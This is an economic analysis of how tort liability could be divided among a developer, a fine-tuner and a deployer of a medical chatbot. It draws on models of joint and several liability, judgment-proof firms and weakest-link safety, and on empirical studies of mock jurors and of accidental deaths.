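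The best-known recent proposal for payments above the loss concerns cars. Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers a future in which most vehicles drive themselves, so driver fault no longer matters. Suppose two such vehicles collide and each owner loses $25,000. The accident costs society $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000, so each still bears $25,000, the same as with no liability.

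Shavell proposes that each owner, or the manufacturer of each vehicle, pay the $25,000 to the state. The owners would receive no compensation from each other, so each would bear the full $50,000, partly through vehicle charges if the manufacturers paid. In his example, spending $1,000 more on a safer vehicle prevents 0.025 accidents a year. This saves society $1,250 but saves the owner only $625 under ordinary strict liability, so the owner does not buy it. An owner who bears the full $50,000 would save $1,250, so the safer vehicle would be worth buying.

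Shavell's owners have weak incentives because they are compensated, and the AI firms because they share the loss. The remedy in both cases is to make each party bear the whole loss. Victims in Shavell's scheme would rely on their own insurance. An AI scheme could compensate them, since a patient who does little to cause an accident could receive her $90,000 without much effect on safety. Each of the three firms would pay $90,000 for her stroke, and the remaining $180,000 would go to the state.

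In *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Wagner traces the idea to a "double liability rule" that Finsinger and Pauly proposed in 1990. He thinks lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it. He also questions the theory, because if efficiency required victims to go uncompensated, liability law would have developed in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years.

### What courts know about care

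To set the right standard, a court has to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* (Feldman and Frost, 1998) analyses the formula of the American judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the expected loss from the accident. Shavell doubts that courts could make this comparison well for automated vehicles. They would have to decide, for instance, whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, or how much testing a modified material needs. He expects them to set some standards too high and others too low, and to overlook some precautions. A firm that bears the whole loss has a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, including those a court would overlook.

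Courts would face similar difficulties in deciding how thoroughly a developer should test a language model that others will adapt for medicine. But a poor standard may still be better than sharing. If a court set the standard at 2, half the right level, each firm would choose an effort of 2 and the total cost to society would be 82, compared with 86.7 under equal strict shares. Negligence would keep its advantage until the standard fell to 4/3. In these figures, effort is a single quantity that the court can see. If safety work has many parts and a court examines only some of them, negligence gives firms no reason to do the rest.

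Hidden carelessness is a bigger problem. Suppose patients can prove carelessness in only half of cases, but when they do, they prove it against every careless firm. If careless firms owe only the extra harm, an effort of 2/3 by each firm is an equilibrium. Each expects to spend 6.9, less than the 8 that due care would cost. The expected loss is then 92, compared with 84 under equal strict shares. With these numbers, general carelessness stops being an equilibrium only if patients succeed more than 60% of the time. If careless firms owed the whole loss, a success rate of about 25% would be enough.

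### How mock jurors divide fault

In the United States, juries often decide who was at fault and to what degree. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people make these decisions when generative AI is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short scenarios: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

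The participants divided fault three times. In the first round, they could assign percentages to the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Before the last round, participants learned two legal rules for turning fault into payments, and a live calculator showed what their percentages would mean in dollars.

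Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one. When they had to reassign that fault, much of it did not go to the deployer. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system, then changed this to 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. The deployer's share would have risen to 55% if it had absorbed the AI system's share.

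How common this is depends on the benchmark. In 71 of 97 answers (73%), some of the AI system's fault went to the victim or the user instead of all of it going to the deployer. In 26 of 95 answers (27%), victims or users received more than they would have if the original shares had simply been rescaled to 100%. The lower figure is the better evidence of bias, because the higher one includes participants who merely kept the remaining parties' shares in proportion. The researchers also wrote two of the scenarios so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm, and it is not obvious that the deployer should absorb the AI system's fault in those cases.

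If the patient's loss were $90,000, reducing the deployer's share from 55% to 30% would cut what it owes under several liability from $49,500 to $27,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient would bear the 25% assigned to her but could collect the other $67,500 from the deployer, which would then have to seek contribution from the user.

Participants were better at ranking parties than at measuring their fault. Nguyen and colleagues used participants' answers about who had caused the harm and who could or should have prevented it to predict which of two parties should receive more fault. In the second round, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs. But when the answers about two parties were identical, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs. Kornhauser and Revesz's result holds however a court divides damages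 among careless firms, so this imprecision matters less than it seems. It would matter more if juries blamed careful firms or moved a careless firm's fault to the victim.

The study also tested whether jurors would change their findings to help a victim. Several of the legal rules have thresholds, such as one that makes a defendant liable for the whole loss once it has 51% of the fault. After learning about a threshold rule, participants moved across the threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Overall, the rules made an outcome favouring the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Nguyen and colleagues infer that jurors would rarely invent fault to make a deployer pay. However, participants were not told which parties could afford to pay, so the temptation may have been weaker than in a case against a well-known company.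 The scenarios also had no separate developer, so the results do not show how a jury would divide fault along a supply chain. The researchers expect developers and deployers to settle their shares by contract.

### Care and the amount of activity

A fault test leaves part of the risk unchecked even if courts judge care perfectly. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguishes how carefully a party acts from how much of the activity it does. A careful driver still has some chance of hitting a pedestrian, and the chance grows with every mile. Under negligence the careful driver owes nothing, so he has no financial reason to consider that risk when deciding how much to drive. Careful taxi drivers owe nothing either, so their fares do not include the cost of accidents and people take too many taxis.

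For the pharmacy's chatbot, the amount of activity includes the number of conversations. Suppose the $52,000 expected loss that remains after due care comes from 52,000 conversations a year, or $1 each. Under negligence, the pharmacy would allow a conversation that earned it 40 cents, even though it costs patients $1 on average. The pharmacy would not allow that conversation if it were strictly liable for the whole loss.

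Customers can correct some of this if they know the risks. In Shavell's example of restaurants that may cause food poisoning, diners who know the risk add it to the price of the meal and eat out the right amount, while those who underestimate it eat out too often. A patient who asks a chatbot about her medicines is probably more like the diners who underestimate the risk, since Doshi found that some medical models made more overconfident assertions than their general counterparts.

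Courts seldom set a standard for activity, although in principle they could. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) explain why in *Sharing Residual Liability*. A court can usually verify how careful a party was, but it may not know how much of an activity the party undertook and can hardly measure what the activity was worth to that party. The law therefore influences activity mainly by deciding who bears the loss from accidents that happen despite everyone's care. Negligence leaves this residual loss with victims, and strict liability places it on the injurer.

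Carbonara and colleagues add that the law can split the residual loss, meaning the loss from accidents in which nobody was negligent, without necessarily weakening care. The usual objection that sharing weakens care applies when careless parties can share too. If the law shares only the residual loss, a party that stops being careful loses the benefit of sharing. Their article concerns the split between an injurer and a victim, but the same idea could be applied to a supply chain. Any careless firms would pay the whole loss, and if all three firms were careful, each would pay a third.

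In the three-firm example, each careful firm would then spend 25.3 a year, with 8 going to effort and 17.3 to its share of the remaining loss. If only one firm became careless, it would owe the whole loss and spend at least 60. If all three were careless, each would spend about 29 and could cut that to 8 by meeting the standard, because the other two would then owe everything. So all three take due care, patients receive full compensation, and the payments add up exactly to the loss. Each firm also has some reason to limit its activity, although it pays for only a third of the remaining harm.

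The combined rule needs the same evidence about care as ordinary negligence, but it loses less of the incentive when that evidence is lacking. If courts could never tell careful firms from careless ones, negligence would give firms no incentive, while the combined rule would become equal strict shares and each firm would choose an effort of 4/3.

### Collusion, concealment and withdrawal

Payments above the loss avoid these problems of evidence about care, but they can lead to too much spending on safety when the parties decide together. Shavell's scheme assumes that the owners of the two vehicles are strangers who decide separately. If they decided together, they would face a joint cost of $100,000 for an accident that costs society $50,000, and would spend too much on safety. Firms in an AI supply chain are not strangers, and if the three firms each owed the full loss and planned their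 safety work as one, they would raise their efforts to about 8.3 each. That would reduce the expected loss to zero, but the firms would spend 104 a year to prevent harm worth 100.

The firms would also have a strong reason to hide accidents. If a stroke costs them $270,000 and the patient would receive $90,000 from a claim, they could offer her $150,000 to stay silent and all of them would be better off. Shavell accepts that concealment is a serious problem for his rule. He thinks automated vehicles can avoid this problem because electronic systems will record their movements. This is one reason he hesitates to recommend the rule for other accidents. Chatbot conversations leave records too, but the deployer may hold them, and those records may not show that the patient later had a stroke.

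Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) point out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that bringing in a third party to collect the extra money creates a moral hazard of its own. A private fund that kept $180,000 from every stroke would profit from strokes, and might pay one of the firms to skip a test. Eswaran and Kotwal offer this problem as a reason such schemes are less common than direct supervision.

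Errors about causation would also cost more, because every firm would pay for them. Some patients who take blood thinners will have strokes whatever a chatbot tells them. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, starts from the principle that a party's expected liability should equal the expected loss it adds. In his example, a party adds expected losses of 300 to an existing risk. If courts make the party pay in full whenever it probably caused an ambiguous accident, and nothing otherwise, its expected bill can be 350 or 240, depending on which accidents are ambiguous. If damages are proportional to the probability that the party caused the harm, the bill is 300 in both cases. A scheme that charged each of three firms the full loss would need this kind of correction, or it would triple the overcharge.

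Larger payments also make it more likely that a firm cannot pay. A fine-tuner that would struggle to find $30,000 for its share of the loss from a stroke is even less likely to have $90,000.

Firms that can pay may prefer to leave the market. Suppose the chatbot is worth 120 a year to its makers and users before subtracting the cost of safety work and accidents. That cost is at least 76, so the chatbot is worth running. But if each firm owed the full loss, the three would have to spend a total of 180, so they would shut it down. Miceli and Segerson's rule would not prevent this. If the chatbot cannot run without all three firms, each firm's participation adds the entire harm, unlike at a landfill, where one company can stop dumping while the other continues.

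The state could return the excess as a fixed yearly payment of 34.7 to each firm. The firms' net payments would then equal the expected loss of 52. The refund would not depend on the number of accidents, so it would not weaken the incentive to prevent them. However, the state would have to estimate the expected loss in advance, and a generous refund might lead companies to join the chain just to collect it. The firms would also still have an incentive to collude, because each further accident would cost them three times the harm it did.

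## When one firm's safety work replaces or completes another's

In the three-firm example so far, a unit of safety effort prevents the same amount of harm whatever the other firms do. In practice, many precautions affect how useful others are. If the pharmacy passes every question about stopping a medicine to a pharmacist, it matters less whether the developer trained the model to express doubt. Economists call such precautions substitutes, because each makes the other less useful. Other precautions are complements, which make each other more useful. For example, when the developer warns the pharmacy about a newly discovered fault, neither the warning nor the pharmacy's readiness to act on it can prevent a stroke without the other.

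### Alternative care and joint care

In *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, Landes and Posner (1980) drew a similar distinction for accident law between "alternative care" cases, where it is efficient for only one party to take a precaution, and "joint care" cases, where it is efficient for both to do so.

*Tortfest* (Dillbary, 2013) describes a restaurant and its gas supplier. Either could prevent an accident that would cost a customer $100, the supplier with a $60 detector or the restaurant with a $70 fire extinguisher. If they split the loss equally, each expects to pay $50, so neither buys anything.

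The common law can handle alternative care through indemnity, which moves the whole loss to the party better placed to prevent it. If the gas supplier must indemnify the restaurant, the supplier faces the full $100 loss and buys the detector.

Unequal shares can instead produce duplicate precautions. Suppose a building contractor could prevent a $100 harm for $60 and its subcontractor could prevent it for $10. If the contractor owes 75% of the loss and the subcontractor 25%, Dillbary expects both to pay for precautions, even though one firm's would be enough. The contractor could save its $60 if it knew that the subcontractor had already prevented the harm.

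In joint care cases, a weak incentive to take care is sometimes the right one. Dillbary imagines campers near a $90 cabin, which is safe only if each camper spends $40 to make a campfire safe. Two campers should both do so, because $80 is less than the cabin is worth. Three campers would have to spend $120, so it is cheaper to let the cabin burn and compensate its owner. If three careless campers share the liability, each owes $30, which is less than the $40 precaution, so they choose the cheaper outcome. This works only if each expects the others to be careless. A careless camper who believed the other fires were safe would expect to owe the whole $90, and so would spend the $40 instead.

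### Two makers of one product

In *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, Guttel and Leshem (2014) study two manufacturers that each supply one part of a product. They are strictly liable for a harm of 90. A part is defective with probability 1/3 if its maker takes care and 2/3 if not.

Suppose the product causes harm only if both parts are defective. Expected harm is then 40 if both makers are careless, 20 if one is careful and 10 if both are. One maker's care reduces expected harm by 20 if the other maker is careless but by only 10 if the other is careful, so their precautions are substitutes. If one defective part is enough to cause harm, expected harm is 80 if both makers are careless, 70 if one is careful and 50 if both are. One maker's care then reduces expected harm by 10 if the other is careless and by 20 if the other is careful, so their precautions are complements.

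In this example, a court sets each maker's share of the loss by its relative carelessness. Makers that behaved alike each pay half. If only one was careful, its part was half as likely as the other's to be defective, so it pays a third and the careless maker pays two thirds. The table shows what one maker expects to pay in damages.

| This maker | The other maker | Harm requires two defects | One defect is enough |
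|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Careless | 20 | 40 |
| Careful | Careless | 6.7 | 23.3 |
| Careless | Careful | 13.3 | 46.7 |
| Careful | Careful | 5 | 25 |

Suppose care costs 16. If harm requires two defects, one maker should take care, because that prevents 20 of expected harm. But if only one maker takes care, its own liability falls by only 13.3, from 20 to 6.7, which is less than the cost of care. The other maker's liability falls by the remaining 6.7. Neither maker therefore takes care, and the total cost is 40 instead of 36.

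If one defect is enough, neither maker should take care at this price, since the two would spend 32 to prevent 30 of expected harm. Yet a maker that takes care alone cuts its bill from 40 to 23.3. Of that 16.7 reduction, 10 comes from lower expected harm and 6.7 is shifted to the other maker. Both makers have this incentive, so both take care, and the total cost is 82 instead of 80. Guttel and Leshem call this rent-seeking, because part of the spending only shifts the bill. Consumers are still safer, and the care is excessive only in that it costs more than the harm it prevents.

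This competition comes from the rule that sets the shares. With fixed equal shares, a maker cannot reduce its share by being more careful than the other. The next table uses the same figures to show how expensive care can be before the makers stop taking it.

| Rule | Substitutes: both take care up to | Substitutes: at least one takes care up to | Complements: both take care up to |
|---|---|---|---|
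| Efficient outcome | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Shares by relative carelessness | 8.3 | 13.3 | 16.7, or 21.7 if each expects the other to take care |
| Equal shares | 5 | 10 | 5, or 10 if each expects the other to take care |
| Strict liability on one maker | never | 20 | never |

When the firms' safety efforts are substitutes, sharing liability produces too little care whether shares are equal or based on carelessness, but shares based on carelessness do better. Strict liability on one maker is efficient when only one should take care (the "alternative care" case), but when efforts are complements, it leaves the other maker's part unprotected. Equal shares always produce too little care here, so the finding of too much care does not apply to them. *Shared Liability and Excessive Care* (Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, 2021) shows that excessive care can also arise when several injurers share liability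 under negligence.

If each firm's share of the damages depends on how careless it was, the firms' conduct has to be compared even under a no-fault rule. The injured consumer does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but the firms will argue about it when they divide the damages. For the pharmacy's chatbot, they would need much of the same evidence as in a negligence claim. Under joint and several liability, the patient could still collect her money before the firms settled that argument.

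Better evidence about causes would not remove the distortion. Guttel and Leshem also consider a rule under which a maker pays only if its own part turns out to be defective. If one defect is enough to cause harm, both makers would take care even at a cost of 23.3, above the efficient limit of 15, because a maker whose part is sound pays nothing, even when the other part causes the accident anyway.

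A court could correct the shares if it knew how the parts interact. With substitutes and a care cost below 15, the careless maker should pay 15 of the expected harm of 20, instead of 13.3. With complements, it should pay 45 of the expected harm of 70, instead of 46.7. In both cases the careless maker pays for exactly the harm its carelessness adds, as in Feess and Hege's rule for two firms that check the same system. Guttel and Leshem point out that this conflicts with a common idea of fairness. A maker controls the quality of its own part but not how the product combines the parts, so two equally careless makers could owe different shares for reasons outside their control.

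Cheng (2005) shows in *Redundancy and Reliability* that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable, because the people responsible for it free ride on one another. Guttel and Leshem's figures can illustrate this. The maker of a product with only one part would face an expected loss of 60 without care and 30 with it, so it would spend 16 on care. If a second part is added as a backup and liability is shared by relative carelessness, neither maker takes care, and expected harm rises from 30 to 40.

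### The weakest firm and the best one

Precautions can also combine in other ways. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares computer systems whose reliability depends on many people to a city's defences. The city's safety depends on total effort if a wall's strength comes from the combined work of its builders. It depends on the weakest section if attackers can come over the lowest point of the wall, and on the best effort if the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

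In Varian's total-effort case, each party's cost per unit of effort is constant. The party with the most to gain relative to its costs then does all the work, and the others free ride. The best-effort case gives the same result. In the weakest-link case, no party gains by doing more than the least careful one, so the party with the least to gain relative to its costs limits everyone's effort.

As before, the three AI firms' costs rise with effort, so all three do some work when total effort matters. Suppose that in the weakest-link case, each unit of the lowest effort among the firms prevents 12 units of expected loss, and in the best-effort case, each unit of the highest effort prevents 4.

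| What safety depends on | Expected loss | Efficient outcome | Equal strict shares | Strict liability on one firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 100 − 4 × total | 52 | 84 | 84 |
| Weakest link | 100 − 12 × lowest | 52 | 52 to 100 | 100 |
| Best effort | 100 − 4 × highest | 84 | 94.7 | 84 |

In the weakest-link case, equal shares can produce the efficient outcome even though the payments add up exactly to the loss. If all three firms chose an effort of 4 and one cut its effort to 3.9, the expected loss would rise by 1.2. That firm would owe a third of the increase, 0.4, which is slightly more than the 0.395 it would save. Holmstrom's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each member's effort has its own smooth effect on the result, and here extra effort by one firm alone has no effect. Varian proves a general version in which any number of identical parties reach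 the efficient level of reliability.

However, the table shows a range from 52 to 100 because an outcome with no safety effort is also stable. If the other two firms do nothing, the third has no reason to start. Varian thinks the best of the stable outcomes is the most likely, because every party prefers it. A legal standard of care can also give the parties a level of effort to expect from one another.

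Unequal shares do more damage in the weakest-link case. If the developer bears 60% of the loss and the other two firms bear 20% each, the other two will stop at an effort of 2.4. The developer will stop there too, which leaves an expected loss of 71.2. Differences in cost have a similar effect, because the firm with the most expensive safety work sets the limit. Varian adds that if parties' costs vary at random, a larger group tends to be more reliable when reliability depends on total effort and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. A long AI supply chain is more likely than a short one to include a firm whose safety work is very expensive.

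The right form of liability also depends on how the firms' efforts combine. In Varian's total-effort case, making the party with the lowest costs pay for everyone's losses produces efficient effort, though he cautions that this holds only in rather special circumstances. Strict liability generally fails in the weakest-link case. Negligence with the right standard can support efficient effort in all of his cases, which is consistent with Kornhauser and Revesz's result.

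### When the developer moves first

AI firms do safety work in sequence, from the developer to the deployer. Guttel and Leshem show that this order can solve coordination problems but not the distortion in incentives.

Suppose the two makers' precautions are substitutes, each maker's share of liability depends on how careless it was, and care costs 12. The maker that moves first takes no care, knowing that the second will then prefer to take it. The first expects to pay 13.3, and the second 18.7 including the cost of care. This is efficient because only one of them should take care at this cost. If care cost 9, both should take it, but the first would still leave it to the second. If care cost 16, neither would take care, whichever moved first.

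When two makers' safety efforts are complements and care costs 18, makers that decide at the same time might both take care only because each expects the other to. If they decide in turn, the first declines to take care, the second does the same, and each pays 40 instead of 43. At a cost of 16, both still take care when neither should.

Fixed equal shares change what the first mover does when the two firms' safety work is complementary. If care costs 8, both makers should take it. When they decide at the same time, they might not, because neither wants to be the only careful one. When they decide in turn, the first takes care, which gives the second a reason to do the same, and each spends 33 instead of 40. A developer could get the fine-tuner to take care this way if the fine-tuner can see what the developer did, but commercial secrecy makes that less likely.

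Varian finds that when reliability depends on total effort, having parties move in sequence never improves it and can reduce it. If the party that would otherwise have done the work moves first, it can do nothing and leave the work to a party with less to gain. He therefore recommends that the party with the lower benefit relative to cost go first. In an AI supply chain, the developer moves first, and a regulator cannot change that order. If the developer also has the most to lose from an accident relative to its safety costs, this is the less favourable order.

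### Which pattern fits AI

In Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain, the risk of accidents at a downstream firm depends on the combined safety data that the firm and the developer collect. The developer's data count for less because they are less relevant to the downstream task. Each downstream firm aims for a certain total, so when the developer collects more, the firm collects less. As long as the downstream firms still collect some data, extra data from the developer saves them money without making their products safer.

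In the simplest version of the model by Laufer and colleagues, the firms' safety work is initially additive. The firm that adapts the AI model adds the same amount of safety whatever level it receives, so an improvement by the developer reaches the final product in full. A legal minimum that applies only to the adapting firm can change this. If the minimum is higher than the level the firm would have chosen, the firm brings the product up to that level and no further. Additional work by the developer then reduces the work left for the adapting firm instead of making the product safer. This explains how weak regulation of one firm can backfire, and shows that a legal rule can turn independent precautions into substitutes.

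Under both models' assumptions, downstream work never makes a product less safe. However, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), *SafeTune* (2026) and *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) find that later fine-tuning often weakens the safeguards a developer built into a model, although the extent varies widely.

These safeguards are closer to a weakest-link case, in which a patient benefits only if the developer built the protection in and the fine-tuner preserved or restored it. *SafeTune* also found that a fine-tuner could quickly recover much of the lost safety in a medical model with little effect on its clinical accuracy. The recovered model behaved more like the original, so the fine-tuner's repair depended on the quality of the developer's work.

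Repairing the damage may be cheap, but a firm first has to discover it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* argues that a robust estimate of a fine-tuned model's safety requires several rounds of training and testing under the different settings that users might choose. The cost could be significant for a small medical software company, and in a weakest-link case, a limit on that company's safety effort also limits the developer's.

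A deployer's safeguards are more like a backup to the developer's. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes defence in depth, which limits the damage when a single safeguard fails, and finds that combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens protection. If harm occurs only when every layer fails, the layers are substitutes in Guttel and Leshem's sense. They protect patients well if every firm maintains its layer, but each firm has a reason to rely on the others' layers instead of maintaining its own. Layers also add less protection if they share a weakness. For example, a filter that uses the same base model as the chatbot may miss the chatbot's dangerous answers.

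Some deployer safeguards are poor substitutes for a safe model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* tested 72 models with harmful instructions in a simulated patient room. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt reduced violations only modestly among the least safe models. The choice of model seemed to matter much more. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models whose weights anyone can download. The test involved commands to a robot, so these rates do not carry over to patients' questions about medicines. But a pharmacy would take a considerable risk if it relied on a written reminder to make up for an unsafe model. Having a human pharmacist review urgent cases is a more independent safeguard, though it costs more.

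If the three firms test the chatbot for different faults, each fault they find removes some risk, so their total effort matters. Responding to a serious fault is a best-effort task because one firm's action is enough. The developer can withdraw access to a model it hosts, or the deployer can take the chatbot offline. The table sorts the main tasks by pattern, though none of them fits a single pattern perfectly.

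| Safety task | Closest pattern | Likely problem with equal strict shares |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for different faults | Total effort | Every firm does some testing, but too little |
| Building safeguards into a model and preserving them in fine-tuning | Weakest link | Each firm may do little because it expects little from the other |
| Warning of a fault and acting on the warning | Weakest link | A warning is wasted if the recipient ignores it |
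| Making the model safe and checking its answers | Substitutes | A firm may rely on another firm's safeguard |
| Switching off a faulty chatbot | Best effort | Each firm may wait for another to act |

A legislature could therefore give one firm a clear duty to switch the chatbot off, and still make the developer and the fine-tuner share liability for safeguards that both must maintain. Dividing liability in the same proportions for every kind of accident will suit some safety tasks badly.

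A real product also combines these patterns. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer if either the developer's or the fine-tuner's work is defective, and the patient is harmed only if the deployer's check also fails. Using Guttel and Leshem's loss of 90 and their defect probabilities, suppose also that care costs each firm 4. If all three take care, expected harm is 16.7 and the total cost is 28.7, the lowest possible. When the firms are strictly liable for equal shares of the harm, the deployer takes care because doing so reduces its expected liability by at least 5.6. Once the deployer takes care, the developer and the fine-tuner would each reduce their expected liability by at most 2.2 by taking care, which is less than the 4 it costs. Neither does, and expected harm is 26.7.

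The developer and the fine-tuner would not take care even if they decided together, because they would spend 8 to reduce their combined bill by 6.7. Different fixed shares would not solve the problem, because the deployer needs at least 24% of the liability to make its check worthwhile and the other two would together need at least 80%.

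## What happens when some firms cannot pay

The three-firm example assumed that every firm could pay its share. But the firms that adapt AI models are often small, and one faulty release could harm more patients than such a firm could compensate. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how limited assets weaken the incentive to take care. A party with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one when it decides how careful to be, because it would lose everything either way. Shavell proves that under strict liability, a party with very few assets takes no care, and that once assets exceed a certain level, care rises with them.

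Suppose the fine-tuner alone is strictly liable for the patient's loss of 90, and the test it left out costs 3. Testing would cut the chance of a stroke from 10% to 5%. If the fine-tuner could pay in full, testing would reduce its expected liability by 4.5, as before. If it had assets of only 40, it could pay no more than that, so testing would save it only 2 and it would skip the test. It would need assets of at least 60 for the saving to cover the cost of the test.

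Negligence works better for poor firms because due care removes their liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. If a court would count the skipped test as carelessness and make the fine-tuner pay the whole loss, testing would remove the entire 10% risk of losing its assets, so assets of 30 would be enough. But if patients could prove carelessness in only half of cases, the fine-tuner would again need 60. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* also finds that negligence may lose its advantage when the analysis considers whether the injurer caused the harm.

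Low assets weaken the case for making one firm bear all the liability. A solely liable fine-tuner with assets of 30 saves 1.5 by testing, the same amount it would save if liability were split equally and its share were 30. Sole liability would therefore add nothing to the fine-tuner's incentive, and it would leave the developer and the deployer with no incentive.

Judgment-proof firms may also take on too much risky business. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A small firm might likewise fine-tune a model for emergency medicine when a richer firm, with more to lose, would decide against it.

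### The domino effect

When one firm can't pay its share, whether joint and several liability makes the others more careful depends on how much they own.

Kornhauser and Revesz show this with their landfill example, in which one of the two firms now has no assets. That firm ignores the damage and dumps until another tonne would save it no money.

Suppose that dumping x tonnes saves a firm 80x − 4x² in production costs, and that the damage is again the square of the total tonnage. The firm without assets dumps 10 tonnes. Under strict joint and several liability, the second firm owes all of the damage. If it can pay, its best choice is 6 tonnes, which saves it 336 and costs it 256 in damages, a net gain of 80. Dumping 10 tonnes would save it 400, but it would also owe 400. If the firm has only 300 to lose, however, it dumps 10 tonnes, because it saves 400 and pays only 300, a net gain of 100.

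Under several liability, the same firm would dump 7 tonnes and save 364. Total damage would be 289, and the firm would pay in proportion to its waste. Its share would be seven seventeenths, or 119, leaving it 245 ahead. If it dumped 10 tonnes, it would owe 200 and be only 200 ahead. Because the firm can afford its share of the damage, it has a reason to limit that damage.

| Second firm's assets | Its waste under joint and several liability | Its waste under several liability | Damage under joint and several liability | Damage under several liability |
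|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 155 | 10 | 10 | 400 | 400 |
| 155 to 320 | 10 | 7 | 400 | 289 |
| Above 320 | 6 | 7 | 256 | 289 |

Joint and several liability produces more care than several liability only when the second firm is rich. When the second firm has moderate wealth, joint and several liability produces less care, because the first firm's insolvency leaves the second with a bill so large that it acts as if it were insolvent too. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. When the second firm is poor, both rules produce the same level of care.

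The model assumes that each firm's assets are fixed, but a real firm can pay out its profits or put a risky business in a separate company. Kornhauser and Revesz cite work by Watts in which the domino effect disappears because one firm's chance of insolvency does not depend on the other's.

Jacob and Lovat (2016) point out in *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors* that the landfill firms influence the size of damage that is certain to occur. If care only makes a loss of fixed size less likely, joint and several liability produces at least as much care as several liability. For example, a firm with assets of 40 that faces a loss of 90 has a stronger incentive to take care under joint and several liability, where it stands to lose 40, than under several liability with three equal shares, where it stands to lose 30. The domino effect is more of a danger when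 harm accumulates, for example if a chatbot injures some patients every year and the yearly total depends on the firms' care.

### Why American states changed the rule

In *The consequences of being even 1% liable when two or more defendants are at fault*, the law firm Kennedys describes a California case in which Los Angeles was 22% responsible for an injury but had to pay the entire judgment because the driver who shared the blame could not pay. In 1986, California voters limited joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings. For pain and suffering, each defendant now owes only its own share.

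Some states have chosen a rule between the two. In New Hampshire, if a victim cannot collect one defendant's share, a court can divide it among the other defendants. *Sidestepping the Repeal of Joint and Several Liability* works through a case in which a subcontractor owes $4.95 million and the general contractor owes $50,000. If the victims could collect only about $1.6 million from the subcontractor, the court would add the missing $3.35 million to what the contractor owes.

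Solvent defendants do not always make up the whole shortfall, even under joint and several liability. In an example by Kornhauser and Revesz, a victim claims $100 from two equally responsible defendants and has an independent 50% chance of winning against each. If both can pay, the victim expects to recover $75, or $37.50 from each. If one has only $40, the victim expects $20 from that defendant and $40 from the other, for a total of $60. The solvent defendant's expected payment rises by $2.50, but the victim's expected recovery falls by $15, because the victim might win only against the defendant who can't pay in full.

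### Accidental deaths after the reforms

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) argue in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* that ending joint and several liability can increase safety when one party is judgment-proof, even though nobody then pays that party's share. Under joint and several liability, a rich defendant gains little by proving that a judgment-proof party was also responsible, because it has to pay that party's share anyway. Once each defendant owes only its own share, the rich defendant can reduce what it owes by bringing the judgment-proof party into court.

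The penniless party still can't pay damages, but it may have to provide evidence and appear in court, which it can avoid by preventing the accident. If the time and disruption of a court case were equivalent to losing 20 for the fine-tuner's owners, a test that halved the 10% risk of an accident would save them 1 a year on average, compared with nothing if nobody would take them to court.

On the other hand, rich defendants have less to lose after the reform. In a working paper with the same title, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009) accept that accidents should increase if the rich parties are the ones best able to prevent them. In their model, where courts observe care imperfectly, joint and several liability makes the rich party too careful and the poor party not careful enough. Dividing the damages gives both parties too little incentive to take care if their precautions are substitutes,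 and too much if they are complements. Overall, the reform could increase or reduce accidents.

To measure this, Carvell and colleagues used all US death certificates from 1981 to 2004. They counted any new rule as a reform if it required a defendant to bear some minimum share of responsibility, commonly 50%, before it could owe the whole loss. Most of the reforms took effect between 1985 and 1992. They left out car accidents, which many other state laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. That left about 51,700 deaths a year, and falls were the most common cause. In a 1992 survey of courts in large counties, more than half of lawsuits over comparable accidents named at least two defendants.

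The researchers compared changes in death rates between states that had reformed and states that had not. They allowed each state its own long-term trend and adjusted for factors such as age, income and alcohol consumption. Reform was associated with a 2.8% fall in the death rate (95% confidence interval roughly 0.9% to 4.7%), which would mean 1,433 fewer deaths a year if every state reformed. After they adjusted for other changes to liability law, the fall was 3.4%, or 1,738 deaths.

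The fall was about 6% for children up to five and 4% to 5% for people aged 65 and over. For working-age adults it was only about 1% and not statistically significant. Carvell and colleagues suggest that landlords and similar parties became more careful, while employers responded more to workplace regulation and compensation schemes. The fall also grew with time, from 2.1% for reforms up to two years old to 4.6% for those over five years old.

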